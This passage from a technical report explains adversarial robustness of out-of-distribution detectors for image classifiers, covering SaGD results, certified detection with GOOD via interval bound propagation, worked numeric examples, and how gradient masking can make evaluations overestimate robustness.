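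Longer attacks don't show whether SaGD can withstand an attack on its distance. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 94.18% after 100 steps of an adaptive version of PGD, 94.50% after 1,000 steps and 93.01% under AutoAttack. This PGD is "adaptive" because it adjusts its own step size, whereas an adaptive attack in this report's sense would target SaGD's distance. Such an attack is straightforward to write, because for a fixed neighbour the gradient of the distance is $J_z^{\top}(z-z_k)/\|z-z_k\|_2$. In the *TriScore* tests on Swin-T described earlier, adding the score to a label attack raised the attack's success rate from 16.3% to 99.3%.

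Although this test is weak, the experiments with parts of SaGD removed still provide evidence about training. The sharpness-aware step reduced the average FPR95 from 32.35% to 27.68% but raised the average AUROC by only 0.35 points, while training on Jitter images raised it by more than 14 points. The choice of training attack mattered even more. A version trained on FGSM images had an AUROC of 91.20% under FGSM and 52.23% on unaltered images. It seems to have learned something specific to FGSM perturbations, so a test using only FGSM would have made a nearly useless detector look good. Li and colleagues report no classification accuracy for any version.

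### A limit for every altered image

A certified detector comes with a proof that no perturbation within the limit can move the score past a stated value. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) proved upper bounds on the confidence, or highest class probability, of classifiers trained with a method called GOOD. If the confidence can't exceed $c$, the MSP score used here can't fall below $-c$.

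The method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with a range. A colour value $x_i$ becomes the range from $x_i-\epsilon$ to $x_i+\epsilon$. If $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper ends of one layer's ranges, the ends for the next layer are

$$u' = \sigma\big(W^+u + W^-l + b\big), \qquad l' = \sigma\big(W^+l + W^-u + b\big)$$

Here $W^+$ holds the positive weights, $W^-$ holds the negative ones and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is highest when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom.

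Take one neuron with two pixels and output

$$z = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5)$$

If an image has two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.4, and an attack can change each by at most 0.1, the first pixel can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5.

| | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum before ReLU | Output $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Highest output | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
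| Lowest output | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |

Suppose the network has two classes, with logits $3z$ and 0. The original image has a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-0.9})$, or 71%. No altered image within the limit can exceed $1/(1+e^{-2.4})$, or 91.7%. A detector that accepts only images with a confidence of at least 93% will therefore reject all of them, whatever the attack.

For a single neuron these bounds are exact, but in a deep network they can be much too wide. If a later layer subtracts two neurons that both compute this $z$, the true result is always zero. The interval method treats the neurons as independent and returns a range from −0.8 to 0.8. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. GOOD avoids some of this at the last layer by subtracting the weights of two classes before computing the range of their logit difference. With $\overline{f_k-f_j}$ as the upper end of that range, the confidence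 is at most

$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-\overline{f_k-f_j}}}$$

An ordinary network has such wide ranges that this limit proves nothing, so GOOD trains the network to make them narrow. Alongside the usual loss on familiar images, it uses the following loss for each outlier:

$$\log\left(\frac{B^2}{2}+1\right), \qquad B = \max_{k,j}\,\overline{f_k-f_j}$$

The logarithm is needed because $B$ can start out several orders of magnitude larger than the loss on familiar images. Training also raises the perturbation limit gradually, since adding the full bound at once can make the network give uniform predictions for every input.

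Some outliers show objects from the familiar classes, and forcing low confidence on them lowers confidence on familiar images too. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore also trained versions by applying the perturbation limit only to the easier outliers in each batch. For GOOD-80 they applied it to the easiest 80%, and for GOOD-100 they applied it to all the outliers.

### How strong are the guarantees?

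The true worst-case AUROC is at least the guaranteed AUROC, which uses the proven limit on each image's score, and, apart from sampling error, at most the attacked AUROC, which comes from the strongest attack Bitterwolf and colleagues could find. ACET trains on attacked outliers but provides no proof. The perturbation limits were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10, or about 77, 8 and 2.6 brightness levels.

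| Familiar / unfamiliar data (2020) | Training | Accuracy | No attack | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST / clothing | Ordinary | 99.4% | 98.0% | 34.2% | 0.0% |
| MNIST / clothing | GOOD-100 | 98.7% | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| MNIST / letters | GOOD-100 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.5% | 95.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | GOOD-100 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
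| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | GOOD-80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | GOOD-100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

On SVHN, no attack can bring the AUROC below 98.1%, not even one that hasn't been invented yet, and the network is no less accurate than an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the better guarantee lowers AUROC on unaltered images by about 14 points. GOOD-80 avoids that loss, but its guaranteed AUROC is below chance.

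ACET's much higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 doesn't establish that it is stronger than GOOD, because ACET's figure comes from a test and GOOD's from a proof. ACET's guaranteed AUROC of zero means only that the interval method proved nothing about it. Its true worst case could be close to 74.5% or far below it.

GOOD loses little accuracy because it constrains only the outliers. Certifying the labels of familiar images is harder, and Bitterwolf and colleagues cite an interval-trained CIFAR-10 classifier with 71.2% accuracy at a limit of 2/255. Because GOOD doesn't constrain familiar images, its guarantee covers only out-to-in attacks, and an attacker may still be able to make the detector reject familiar images.

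Later methods combine certification with other techniques. ProoD (2022) also uses interval bounds. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) adds noise to the image, then removes it with a diffusion model. This gives an upper limit on confidence that also applies to standard detectors. Azizmalayeri and colleagues wrote in 2022 that certified defences couldn't yet compete with adversarial training against perturbations of 8/255, about three times GOOD's limit for CIFAR-10.

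### When the gradient is zero

A failed gradient attack can mean that the detector is robust or that the attacker had no gradient to follow. The neuron above can produce both cases. Suppose the image has pixels (0.2, 0.5) and the limit is 0.3. The sum before ReLU is −0.6, so $z$ is 0 and the confidence is 50%. A small change to either pixel leaves $z$ at 0, so the gradient is zero. FGSM therefore returns the same image, even after 500 steps.

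Yet the image (0.5, 0.2) is within the limit. Its sum is 0.9, which gives a confidence of 93.7%, so the detector with the 93% threshold accepts it. The interval bound reveals this danger immediately because it doesn't use gradients with respect to the pixels.

A random start can help. If each pixel's starting value is chosen uniformly at random from its permitted range, about 19% of starts land where the gradient isn't zero. With five starts, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. The chance can be much smaller in a large image, because the effects of random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel.

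Bitterwolf and colleagues met this problem with GOOD on MNIST, where the gradient was exactly zero for most unfamiliar images. Their standard attack ran for 500 steps from five random starts, but with a limit of 0.3, the random start often moved an image into a flat region, so they started within 0.01 of the original image instead.

They also added an attack designed for these networks. It first increases the contrast as far as the limit allows, setting pixels above 0.7 to 1 and lowering all others by 0.3, with a minimum of 0. These images were more likely to have a usable gradient. PGD then runs for 200 steps. Whenever a step fails to raise the confidence, the attack undoes it and halves the step size, since a large step could land in another flat region.

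Finally, they started attacks from the best altered images found in attacks on every other network. For each image, they kept the highest confidence that any attack had reached. The borrowed images mattered most for CEDA, a training method similar to outlier exposure, which had looked much more robust without them.

Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that some AUROCs measured under attack may still be higher than the true worst case. For GOOD-100 on MNIST, the worst-case AUROC against handwritten letters could lie anywhere between the 3.3% lower bound they proved and the 53.8% they measured under attack.
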